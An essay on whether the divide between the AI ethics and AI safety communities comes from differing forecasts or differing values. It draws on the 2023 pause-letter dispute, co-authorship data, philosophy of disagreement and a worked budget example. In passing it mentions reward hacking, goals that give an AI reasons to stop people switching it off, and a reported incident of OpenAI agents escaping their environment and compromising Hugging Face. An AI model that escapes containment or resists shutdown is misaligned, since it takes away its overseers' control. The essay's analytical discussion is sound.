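# Is the divide between AI ethics and AI safety about facts or about values?

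## Who are the two communities, and what do they disagree about?

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and campaigners who want to restrain the companies and governments that build and use artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work mainly on the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and the concentration of power in a few corporations. People in AI safety work mainly on preventing a catastrophe from very capable AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Although they share the aim of restraint, the two communities have often treated each other as opponents.

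*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than humans could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people must do the work of matching its goals to human ones (usually called "alignment") before it exists. Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. He and Nate Soares made this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into an engineering programme by describing five problems that engineers could start on at once. These included reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score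 well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot check in full. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has heavily influenced the field. The safety community's best-known allies in academic computer science include Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

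AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. A landmark was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. Gebru joined Google that year, hoping to change the company from within. According to *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM, Google dismissed Gebru abruptly and publicly, and Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Other prominent figures are the linguist Emily M. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who formerly oversaw ethical AI research at Google. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of the biases and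 environmental costs of large language models. The "parrot" of the title is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them.

The two traditions also explain failure differently. When an AI system causes harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the society that produced the data and the product, and to ask whose interests the objective served.

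### The pause letter and the reply

The best-known clash between them began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also made a longer list of demands that drew less attention: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, liability for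 harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. It received 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

The letter opened with the claim that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote to that sentence cited *Stochastic Parrots* alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Mitchell and her three co-authors on the parrots paper objected to being cited alongside Bostrom's book. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. On 31 March all four published a reply through Gebru's institute.

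Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointing out that they had proposed them in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out these recommendations and steered attention to the risks of imagined digital minds. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the other dangers they named: worker exploitation and "massive data theft" for the profit of a handful of firms, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also attacked FLI's outlook, which they identified as longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what anyone does today. They rejected the premise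 that society must adapt to whatever the labs produce, and called the race to build ever larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task) was possible and would arrive sooner than many expected, though it acknowledged that it might be wrong. It said it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

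Part of this quarrel is about a forecast. FLI expected human-level AI fairly soon, and the four authors thought the prospect was imaginary. But their charges about stolen data, underpaid workers and the profit motive do not depend on whether or when AGI arrives. The two sides also shared many recommendations, which would be odd if they wanted opposite things.

### How little the two communities work together

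Open letters select for people who like to argue, so it is useful to also measure the divide by who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller did this with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out the 6,442 papers that dealt with ethics or safety. Of these, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 were purely about safety, and 609 were mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

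That is the study's strongest result, and it holds up against random networks of the same shape. The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the detailed results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "ethics" and "safety" labels at random, the figure fell only slightly, to 86.4%. So most of this concentration seems to be a general feature of academic co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else, rather than something specific to ethics and safety.

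Co-authorship distances also give mixed evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if researchers were labeled at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is lower still, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers, and the field may be scattered rather than split into two camps.

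Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed", meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. The bar is low, since one stray match is enough and the lists include words as broad as "testing" and "transparency". Still, the headline figure of 83.1% is arithmetically consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if every author in the calculation is counted as one or the other, with no mixed group.

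Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They may be right, but co-authorship can't settle the question, because two people who never write together may agree about nearly everything, or may have read each other's work closely and decided not to collaborate.

### What is in dispute

People who describe "the divide" usually mean one of four disagreements, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the others.

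One disagreement is about what to work on first. The reply called for attention to harms that were already happening, and critics of AI safety often add that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from those harms. FLI held that the two sets of concerns "are not mutually exclusive challenges". People can share both sets of concerns, but the two may still compete for research funding and legislators' time. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later argued in Scientific American for focusing on existing harms, contrasting wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care with the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

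The two communities also differ over what to regulate. FLI focused on training runs, and suggested in its FAQ that a pause could apply above some threshold of computation. DAIR's reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, focuses on the conduct of companies and asks regulators to address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A policy designed for one of these targets can miss the other entirely. A cap on computing power would not affect a small facial-recognition system that gets the wrong man arrested, and a rule about disclosing training data would not by itself stop a lab from training something dangerous. A government could still adopt both policies, and each side's list contained items the other could support.

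The two communities also distrust each other's motives. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, as PC Gamer reported, and Tegmark had to deny that the pause was a ploy to slow down Musk's competitors. Suspicion deepened in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were racing to build the technology, were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). To many in AI ethics, the industry seemed to be choosing which of its dangers the public should discuss. Gebru and others made that complaint in a letter reported in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, writing that technology executives and their publicists had defined the risks for far too long while the harms fell on the signers'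 own communities. Many safety researchers, for their part, warned about AI long before it was respectable to do so, and they resent being told that they did it out of corrupt ideology or to help sell software.

The last disagreement is over whether anyone should build very capable AI at all, and it splits the communities internally. Soares wants development to stop and, according to Kaste's (2025) report for NPR, warns that time is running out. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Altman and Hassabis also say they fear extinction, yet they are building. On the ethics side, some people reject the goal itself. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans is both unproductive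 and dangerous, and that it concentrates power in an engineering elite. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. Soares and Bender could therefore both oppose a new frontier model, Soares because it might work and Bender because she thinks the whole project is a mistake.

### People who fit neither camp

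Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the two-camp picture a stereotype and a "false binary". They argue that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people, such as open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and the accelerationists who want AI built faster. They also worry that the stereotype could push people into two exclusive groups, which would leave fewer people able to explain one side to the other and make the conflict more entrenched.

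Some people in the 2023 exchange did not fit neatly into either camp. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work FLI cited, criticised the pause letter, as the parrots authors did. But Dori-Hacohen studied existential threats, a safety researcher's subject, while focusing on present systems, as ethics researchers do. Dori-Hacohen had argued that AI already in use could worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. The signatories' views were mixed too. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them for Communications of the ACM and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that existential risk was not their main concern. They signed because they thought companies were releasing systems too fast, and they worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of large technology firms. These 37 volunteers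 are not a representative sample of the more than thirty thousand signatories, but their answers show that a signature was poor evidence of a person's camp.

Other observers count more than two groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds a third group, driven by business and national security, to the people worried about the far future and the people alarmed by present problems. More recently, Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the subject, that the populist Steve Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen discloses working for an organisation supported by Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety.) Party politics, at least, does not divide along the old line between ethics and safety.

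The divide is still real. After setting the caricatures aside, Bristow and colleagues describe where the communities do differ, and two of these differences matter most here. They suggest that one root of the conflict is how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Safety researchers tend to think this will eventually become possible, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also say that the communities hold different values, independently of any such probability, with safety leaning towards the good of the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics towards those who are worst off now. Better forecasts could in principle end the dispute if it comes mainly from the first difference, but if it comes mainly from the second, it could continue even if both sides agreed on what AI will be able to do,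 when, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

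## What would make the divide empirical, or normative, at root?

A forecast can only end a dispute that depends on it, so the kind of disagreement matters. In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson (1963) distinguished two kinds. People disagree in belief when they believe things that cannot both be true, as doctors may about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or likes less, so that they cannot both get what they want, as when two people plan to dine together and want different restaurants.

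Most disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and the company refuses. They disagree in attitude about the wages, and they may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. Stevenson thought the disagreement in attitude dominates such an argument because it determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union can accept this and still dismiss it, because it gives nobody a reason to change sides. Once the company agrees to pay more, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two still disagree about them. But if they agree about every fact and the company still refuses, the dispute continues.

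The dispute over the pause letter was also partly about facts and partly about values. Even if the Future of Life Institute had proved that AGI was five years away, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors would have had no reason to change their minds about companies taking people's data. By Stevenson's standard, the proof would have been irrelevant to that part of the dispute, even if it was important to the rest.

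Stevenson distinguishes disagreement about attitudes, which is a disagreement in belief, from disagreement in attitude. The two are easy to confuse. Two people who argue over whether most voters will favour a new tax disagree only in belief, and both may hate the tax. Much of the distrust between AI ethics and AI safety involves disagreement about attitudes. People argue angrily over whether Sam Altman warned of extinction out of real fear or in order to steer regulation, but this is a factual question about his motives, which a few candid emails could in principle settle.

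Stevenson also thought that moral judgements mainly express and influence attitudes. Moral realists instead think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone feels about them, so they see a moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs about what is right. Using the distinction here doesn't require settling that debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, both sides can agree that moral disagreements usually come with clashing desires and often arise from conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts. On either theory, a disagreement about what is good, just or owed to someone is normative, and a disagreement about what is, was or will be the case is empirical.

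### What would survive agreement on the facts?

Attitudes often depend on beliefs. Two people who both want fewer murders, for example, may disagree about the death penalty only because one of them thinks it deters murderers. To find out whether a moral disagreement is more fundamental than that, philosophers use a counterfactual test. They ask whether the disagreement would persist if both people agreed on all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned without mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would.

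In Stevenson's clearest illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so more statistics on injuries won't help her persuade him.

Stevenson thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no errors and still have opposed attitudes because of their temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say how likely this was. He considered the opposite assumption, that people who agreed on all the facts would also agree on values, a useful working rule because it keeps people looking for factual mistakes, but he saw no evidence that it was true.

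Researchers have looked for real moral disagreements that don't stem from disagreements about facts. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to factual beliefs, though Michele Moody-Adams later criticised the study. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich drew on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliation helped a man keep his cattle. Doris and colleagues argue, tentatively, that a Northerner and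 a Southerner could know all the same facts and still disagree about such violence.

Critics answer that people who have never reflected systematically on their moral views are not in ideal conditions, so the disagreement might yet disappear. Philosophers also disagree about what the ideal conditions are, including whether strong emotion distorts moral judgement or informs it. For these reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical are premature. This literature therefore doesn't justify certainty that AI ethics and AI safety have irreconcilable values, or that they share the same values at root.

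Another problem with applying the test to AI is that two people who share forecasts of its progress and dangers may still disagree about many other non-moral facts. For example, they may disagree about whether companies obey the rules they sign up to, whether a limit on computing power would slow dangerous research or just move it abroad, and whether legislators who worry about extinction lose interest in discrimination.

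Suppose two regulators both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and care about the same things to the same degree. They have to vote on an agreement under which the labs promise to pause. One expects the labs to comply. The other expects them to cheat as soon as a rival pulls ahead, and thinks the agreement would only give the public a false sense of safety. They vote on opposite sides because they disagree about whether the agreement would work. So even if ethics and safety people came to agree on the risk of catastrophe, their remaining disagreements would not have to be about values.

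In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) classify what people can disagree about more finely. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions, and evaluations. Only evaluations are about what is desirable. A person's probability of catastrophe draws on both forecasts and causal claims, but even if people agreed on this probability, they could still disagree about many other causal claims, as well as definitions and present facts.

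Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, whose disagreement is a good example of one with both empirical and normative sources. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree on two causal questions: whether the gains will go to a few people, and whether the job losses will correct themselves without government action. They also disagree on two evaluative questions: whether the transition is worth the loss of stability, and whether a transition that is good for people on average justifies policy action. Evidence could presumably settle the causal questions, but Koçak and colleagues suggest that the evaluative ones require negotiation. The comparison covers only the reasons the two men gave in interviews, and they might have given others in a face-to-face argument.

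### Reasons and causes

Koçak and colleagues call a point of disagreement a "root" if it is independent of the others, and "derivative" if it would disappear once its root was resolved. This is a logical sense of the word, in which the root of a conclusion is the premise it depends on. But people also use "root" for what led someone to accept a premise, which can be quite different from the logical root.

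A critic of the AI industry might oppose spending public money on controlling AGI because they think AGI is a century away. The logical root of this position is a forecast. But the critic may have come to doubt AGI because the people predicting it were rich executives whom the critic already distrusted for political reasons. In that case, values at least partly caused the forecast. Safety researchers are open to the same suspicion, since someone who has built a career and friendships around the expectation of AGI has reasons to believe in it that have nothing to do with the evidence.

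The best-known research on how values shape factual beliefs is on cultural cognition. In *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, Kahan and Braman point out that people's beliefs about the effects of policies cluster together. An American who thinks that gun control does not reduce violence is also likely to think that global warming poses no serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health, although none of these claims is evidence for the others. If people disagreed only because the science was uncertain or hard to follow, they argue, these beliefs would be scattered at random or vary with education.

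Kahan and Braman's explanation is that people's values are "prior to facts", meaning that they affect both what people believe about a policy's consequences and how much they care about them. They describe several ways this could happen. It is comfortable to believe that what one admires is harmless and what one despises is dangerous, and emotional reactions to an activity affect how risky it seems. They consider trust the most important factor. Hardly anyone can check the evidence on nuclear waste personally, so people rely on others they trust, who tend to share their values. Discussion within the group then amplifies any initial leaning, because the more popular view gets more of the arguments and the doubters keep quiet.

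To test this, Kahan, Braman and their colleagues surveyed 1,800 Americans. They used a scheme from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that places people on two scales, from individualist to communitarian and from hierarchical to egalitarian. The more egalitarian and communitarian people were, the more they worried about global warming, nuclear power and pollution. These worldviews predicted the worries better than gender, race, income, education or political ideology did. Worldviews seem to influence experts too. Kahan and Braman cite Paul Slovic's finding that toxicologists' cultural outlooks help to explain whether they trust animal studies as evidence that a substance causes cancer in people.

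A survey like this cannot by itself establish that values cause beliefs, but experiments have also examined the link. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* reports correlational and experimental evidence that values influence what people think most scientists believe about climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes another experiment, with large samples in the United States and England. People whose values inclined them to opposite views of climate risk became less polarised over the scientific evidence after they learned about geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate to counter warming. The proposed explanation is that geoengineering changed what it meant culturally to take climate change seriously.

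It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies Douglas and Wildavsky's theory to Americans' views of AI, on the idea that a person's fears of different hazards reflect a common worldview. But broad values seem to be a poor guide to what people think of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and grouped them into eleven value profiles without using their views of AI. The share who judged AI favourably ranged only from 49.1% in the least favourable profile to 62.2% in the most favourable, and most of the variation in views of AI was between people with the same profile. The best predictor was general optimism about science and technology, which is a mixture of belief and attitude. However, the survey question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity,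 is too coarse to separate the two communities, since an ethics researcher and a safety researcher might well both answer "bad" for very different reasons.

Even if values did cause much of the difference in forecasts, the difference would still be empirical. Kahan and Braman say that such questions have true answers and that people can come to see them. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 because they dislike Silicon Valley is still making a prediction that can be right or wrong. Cultural cognition affects how easily people can settle the question. Publishing more forecasts may not help much if each community trusts only its own forecasters, and the two seldom write papers together, which is not encouraging. Values can also influence how much evidence a person demands before believing a forecast.

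Beliefs can also change values, as with the child and the coal. Someone who becomes convinced that a catastrophe is near may start to care more about future generations. This complicates the counterfactual test. To learn whether an ethics researcher's disagreement with AI safety depends on a forecast, one has to imagine changing the forecast while keeping the researcher's values the same. Looking at ethics researchers who already expect AGI soon is not enough, because their values may differ from their colleagues' and may be part of why they expect it.

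### Disputes about words

Some disagreements are about neither facts nor values. The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. His main example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The people arguing agree about where the man and the squirrel went.

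Chalmers detects verbal disputes by forbidding the contested word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose two people disagree over whether biased facial recognition is an "AI safety" problem. Without the word "safety", they may find they agree that it leads to wrongful arrests and won't cause human extinction. If nothing else divides them, the dispute was verbal. Chalmers also points out that words can have practical consequences, as when a community decides what counts as "torture" or "terrorism". If a government sets up an institute for "AI safety", the meaning of the phrase may determine what the institute spends its money on, and then people have a good reason to argue over it.

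The same method applies to Bender's claim that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. One can drop the phrase and ask Bender and Soares whether, in twenty years, computer programs will do most of the office work that people do today, and whether their owners will be able to switch them off. If their answers differ, they disagree about more than the phrase.

Disputes can also be partly verbal. Suppose one person calls AI an "existential" threat to a small language community, and another objects that the word refers to human extinction. Chalmers would give the two meanings separate names, perhaps "existential-1" for threats to a community and "existential-2" for threats to humanity. The two people could then agree on which threats fall under each name and still disagree about which kind a government should deal with first.

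Verbal disputes matter here because they too can survive agreement on all the non-moral facts. People who know where the squirrel went can still contradict each other. So a disagreement that passes the counterfactual test may be normative or may be only about words, and forbidding the disputed words is a way to find out which. With moral disputes, this method eventually stops working. Chalmers imagines a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, agreeing about all the non-moral features of an act but disagreeing about whether it is right. If they give up the word "right", they will say "ought" instead, and if they give that up too, they may have no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this a "bedrock" dispute and considers it substantive, because the two people still disagree when there are no more basic terms to turn to.

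Calling a dispute merely verbal is a strong claim. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if the diagnosis is correct, the right response is to declare the dispute over. Clarifying the vocabulary might settle parts of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, but it is hard to imagine it settling the whole quarrel.

### A dispute with two roots

A simple budget shows how facts and values can combine. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A removes 1 unit of present harm. Programme B removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause 1,000 units of harm, cutting a 20% risk, for example, to 19.8%.

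Two advocates have to choose between programme A and programme B. Each assigns a probability *p* to the catastrophe and a weight *w* to a unit of present harm, relative to a unit of harm from the catastrophe. The probability is empirical and the weight is normative. For example, a person might give present harm extra weight because it falls on people who are already badly off. Programme A is worth *w*, and programme B is worth *p* × 0.01 × 1,000, or 10*p*. An advocate should choose B whenever 10*p* is greater than *w*.

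The safety advocate has a forecast of 20% and a weight of 1. For this advocate B is worth 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2 and A is worth 1, so B wins. The ethics advocate has a forecast of 0.12% and a weight of 5, which makes B worth 0.012 and A worth 5. A wins easily. (The two probabilities come from an experiment with worried and sceptical forecasters, and the other numbers are arbitrary.)

Now suppose the ethics advocate accepts the 20% forecast. The value of B rises from 0.012 to 2, but A is still worth 5, so the choice doesn't change. It would have changed if the weight were below 2. With a weight of 1.5, for example, A would be worth less than B, and sharing a forecast would end the dispute over the budget even though the two advocates still had different values.

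At a weight of 5, the four possible combinations of the two advocates' forecasts and weights look like this:

| Forecast | Weight on present harm | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | B (the safety advocate) |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |
| 0.12% | 1 | 1 | 0.012 | A |
| 0.12% | 5 | 5 | 0.012 | A (the ethics advocate) |

Only the safety advocate's forecast and weight together favour B. The safety advocate will therefore move to A if they adopt either the ethics advocate's forecast or weight, while the ethics advocate will move to B only if they adopt both of the safety advocate's numbers.

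The result of the counterfactual test therefore depends on which forecast the two advocates share. If both accept 20%, they still disagree, which suggests that the dispute is about values. If both accept 0.12%, they both choose A, which suggests that the dispute is about the forecast. The result also depends on which weight they share, since they still disagree if both use 1 but agree if both use 5.

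The advocates in the example could also disagree about something other than the forecast or the weight. Both assume that programme B would remove 1% of the risk. Suppose they agreed on a forecast of 20% and a weight of 1, but one of them thought B would remove only 0.4% of the risk. That person would value B at 0.8 and choose A. This is a factual disagreement about how well a research programme works, and agreeing on the probability of catastrophe would not resolve it.

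The harm assigned to the catastrophe also depends on a value judgment. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put it far above 1,000 units. Above about 417,000, even a forecast of 0.12% and a weight of 5 would favour B. Some people would reject the calculation altogether. If they believe that a government must stop wronging its own citizens whatever else the money could buy, no forecast will change their minds, and the weight of 5 does not capture their normative disagreement with the safety advocate.

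For the two advocates in the example, though, the dispute has an empirical root and a normative one, and either can sustain it alone. If they shared the 20% forecast, they would still disagree because their weights differ, and if they shared a weight of 1, they would still disagree because their forecasts differ. A safety advocate who persuaded the ethics advocate of the 20% forecast, and then saw no change in the choice of programme, might wrongly conclude that the forecast had never mattered. If the safety advocate had instead persuaded the ethics advocate to lower the weight to 1, the ethics advocate would still have chosen A because of their own forecast.

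## How far do forecasts decide what people want done?

In the budget example, the ethics advocate accepted a much higher forecast and still chose the same programme. But the weights in that example were arbitrary, and several writers think that forecasts mostly decide what people want done in the real dispute.

### The case that the divide is about facts

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* that debates about AI may look like clashes of values when the two sides are starting from different factual assumptions, which they seldom state. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, sounds contemptuous of caution when he lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that have demoralised society. Newman's explanation is that opponents of regulation generally don't expect AI to be that big a deal, while supporters think it could soon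 have a massive impact, so each side finds the other's proposals baffling.

Expectations about AI differ enormously. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. That year the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Two people with identical values would want very different laws if one took Christiano's forecast seriously and the other took Cowen's seriously.

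Newman thinks most disputes over AI policy come down to five questions: how much AI will change the world and how soon, whether a catastrophe could come without warning, whether countries can cooperate, whether it is safer for one power or for many to hold advanced AI, and whether AIs should have rights. Newman concedes that the question about rights may never have a factual answer, and that people sometimes disagree because their values conflict. Most of Newman's examples are disputes between people who fear catastrophe and people who want faster progress. None of the five questions is about discrimination or working conditions, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to AI ethics.

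Dean Ball, whom Newman quotes, has since become a small test of this idea. Ball opposed SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, because it would regulate "almost entirely speculative risks", and had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would mean acting too late. By September 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Ball as writing that a loss of control "is entirely possible if we do not act", and reports that Ball wants a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Ball's values need not have changed, because the incident was the kind of evidence Ball had wanted to wait for. But the change of employer could also explain the shift, and a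 reporting policy is a modest request.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, applies the factual argument directly to the two communities. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If Whittaker is right, Häggström says, there is a strong case for spending the resources on something else. If the risk is real, work on it is critical, and trying to silence the people who do it is a mistake. The core issue is therefore whether the risk is real, which depends on three premises:

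1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world.
2. People can build it in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

All three are claims about what is or will be true, and Häggström defends them on factual grounds. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and it would be strange if that had happened to produce the best possible mind. On timing, the most respected analysis of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. On goals, Häggström relies on two ideas from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that nearly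 all goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off.

Häggström also gives a good reason to doubt that safety researchers simply care more about future generations. If superintelligence could arrive within years, people don't need an unusual concern for the distant future to fear it, because it could kill them and everyone they love. So this supposed difference in values matters less the sooner people expect superintelligence.

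But even if all three premises are true, the divide might not close. Häggström's argument is about how much attention existential risk deserves, not about who should control a powerful system that works. His own essay discusses Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety who considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race towards it as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Proving the three premises would give Torres another reason to oppose superintelligence, but no reason to trust safety researchers.

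Häggström also suspects that ideology helps explain why some ethics researchers dismiss the risk. People who see every social issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. If so, values have shaped some of the forecasts, as Kahan and Braman would expect. Häggström admits that this is speculation. It rests on the observation that critics of existential risk rarely offer good counterarguments, and on the inference that they probably don't have any. But critics who regard the topic as a distraction have an obvious reason not to write about it at length.

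People who share moral principles still have to trade them off against each other. Confining advanced AI to a few companies, for example, might make a reckless race less likely, but it would concentrate power even further. A government that took extinction seriously might also restrict civil liberties in ways few people would accept if they thought the risk was tiny. How much liberty to give up depends heavily on the forecast, but also on how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth, which a forecast can't settle. This is a problem for a bolder version of the factual argument, which is that no moral principle is at stake and the two sides must therefore disagree about the facts. Its premises are that people in AI ethics would not welcome human extinction, and that AI causing harm now is compatible with it possibly causing a catastrophe later. Both can be true while people still disagree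 about these trade-offs.

If forecasts explain the divide, people should want roughly the same things done when their forecasts match and different things when their forecasts are far apart.

### Different forecasts, similar policies

In April 2025 two groups published widely read accounts of AI's future that seemed incompatible. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, members of both groups published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology".

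They agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all." Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything at a computer at least as well as top humans can. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed in that case. This is unusually close to a real person taking the counterfactual test, since they name in advance a fact that would overturn their view. But they don't say which policies they would then support. They also think strong AGI might arrive more slowly, in which case their framework could remain useful.

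They still disagreed about a good deal:

| Question | Authors of "AI 2027" | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median guesses of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not any time soon |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could limit progress |
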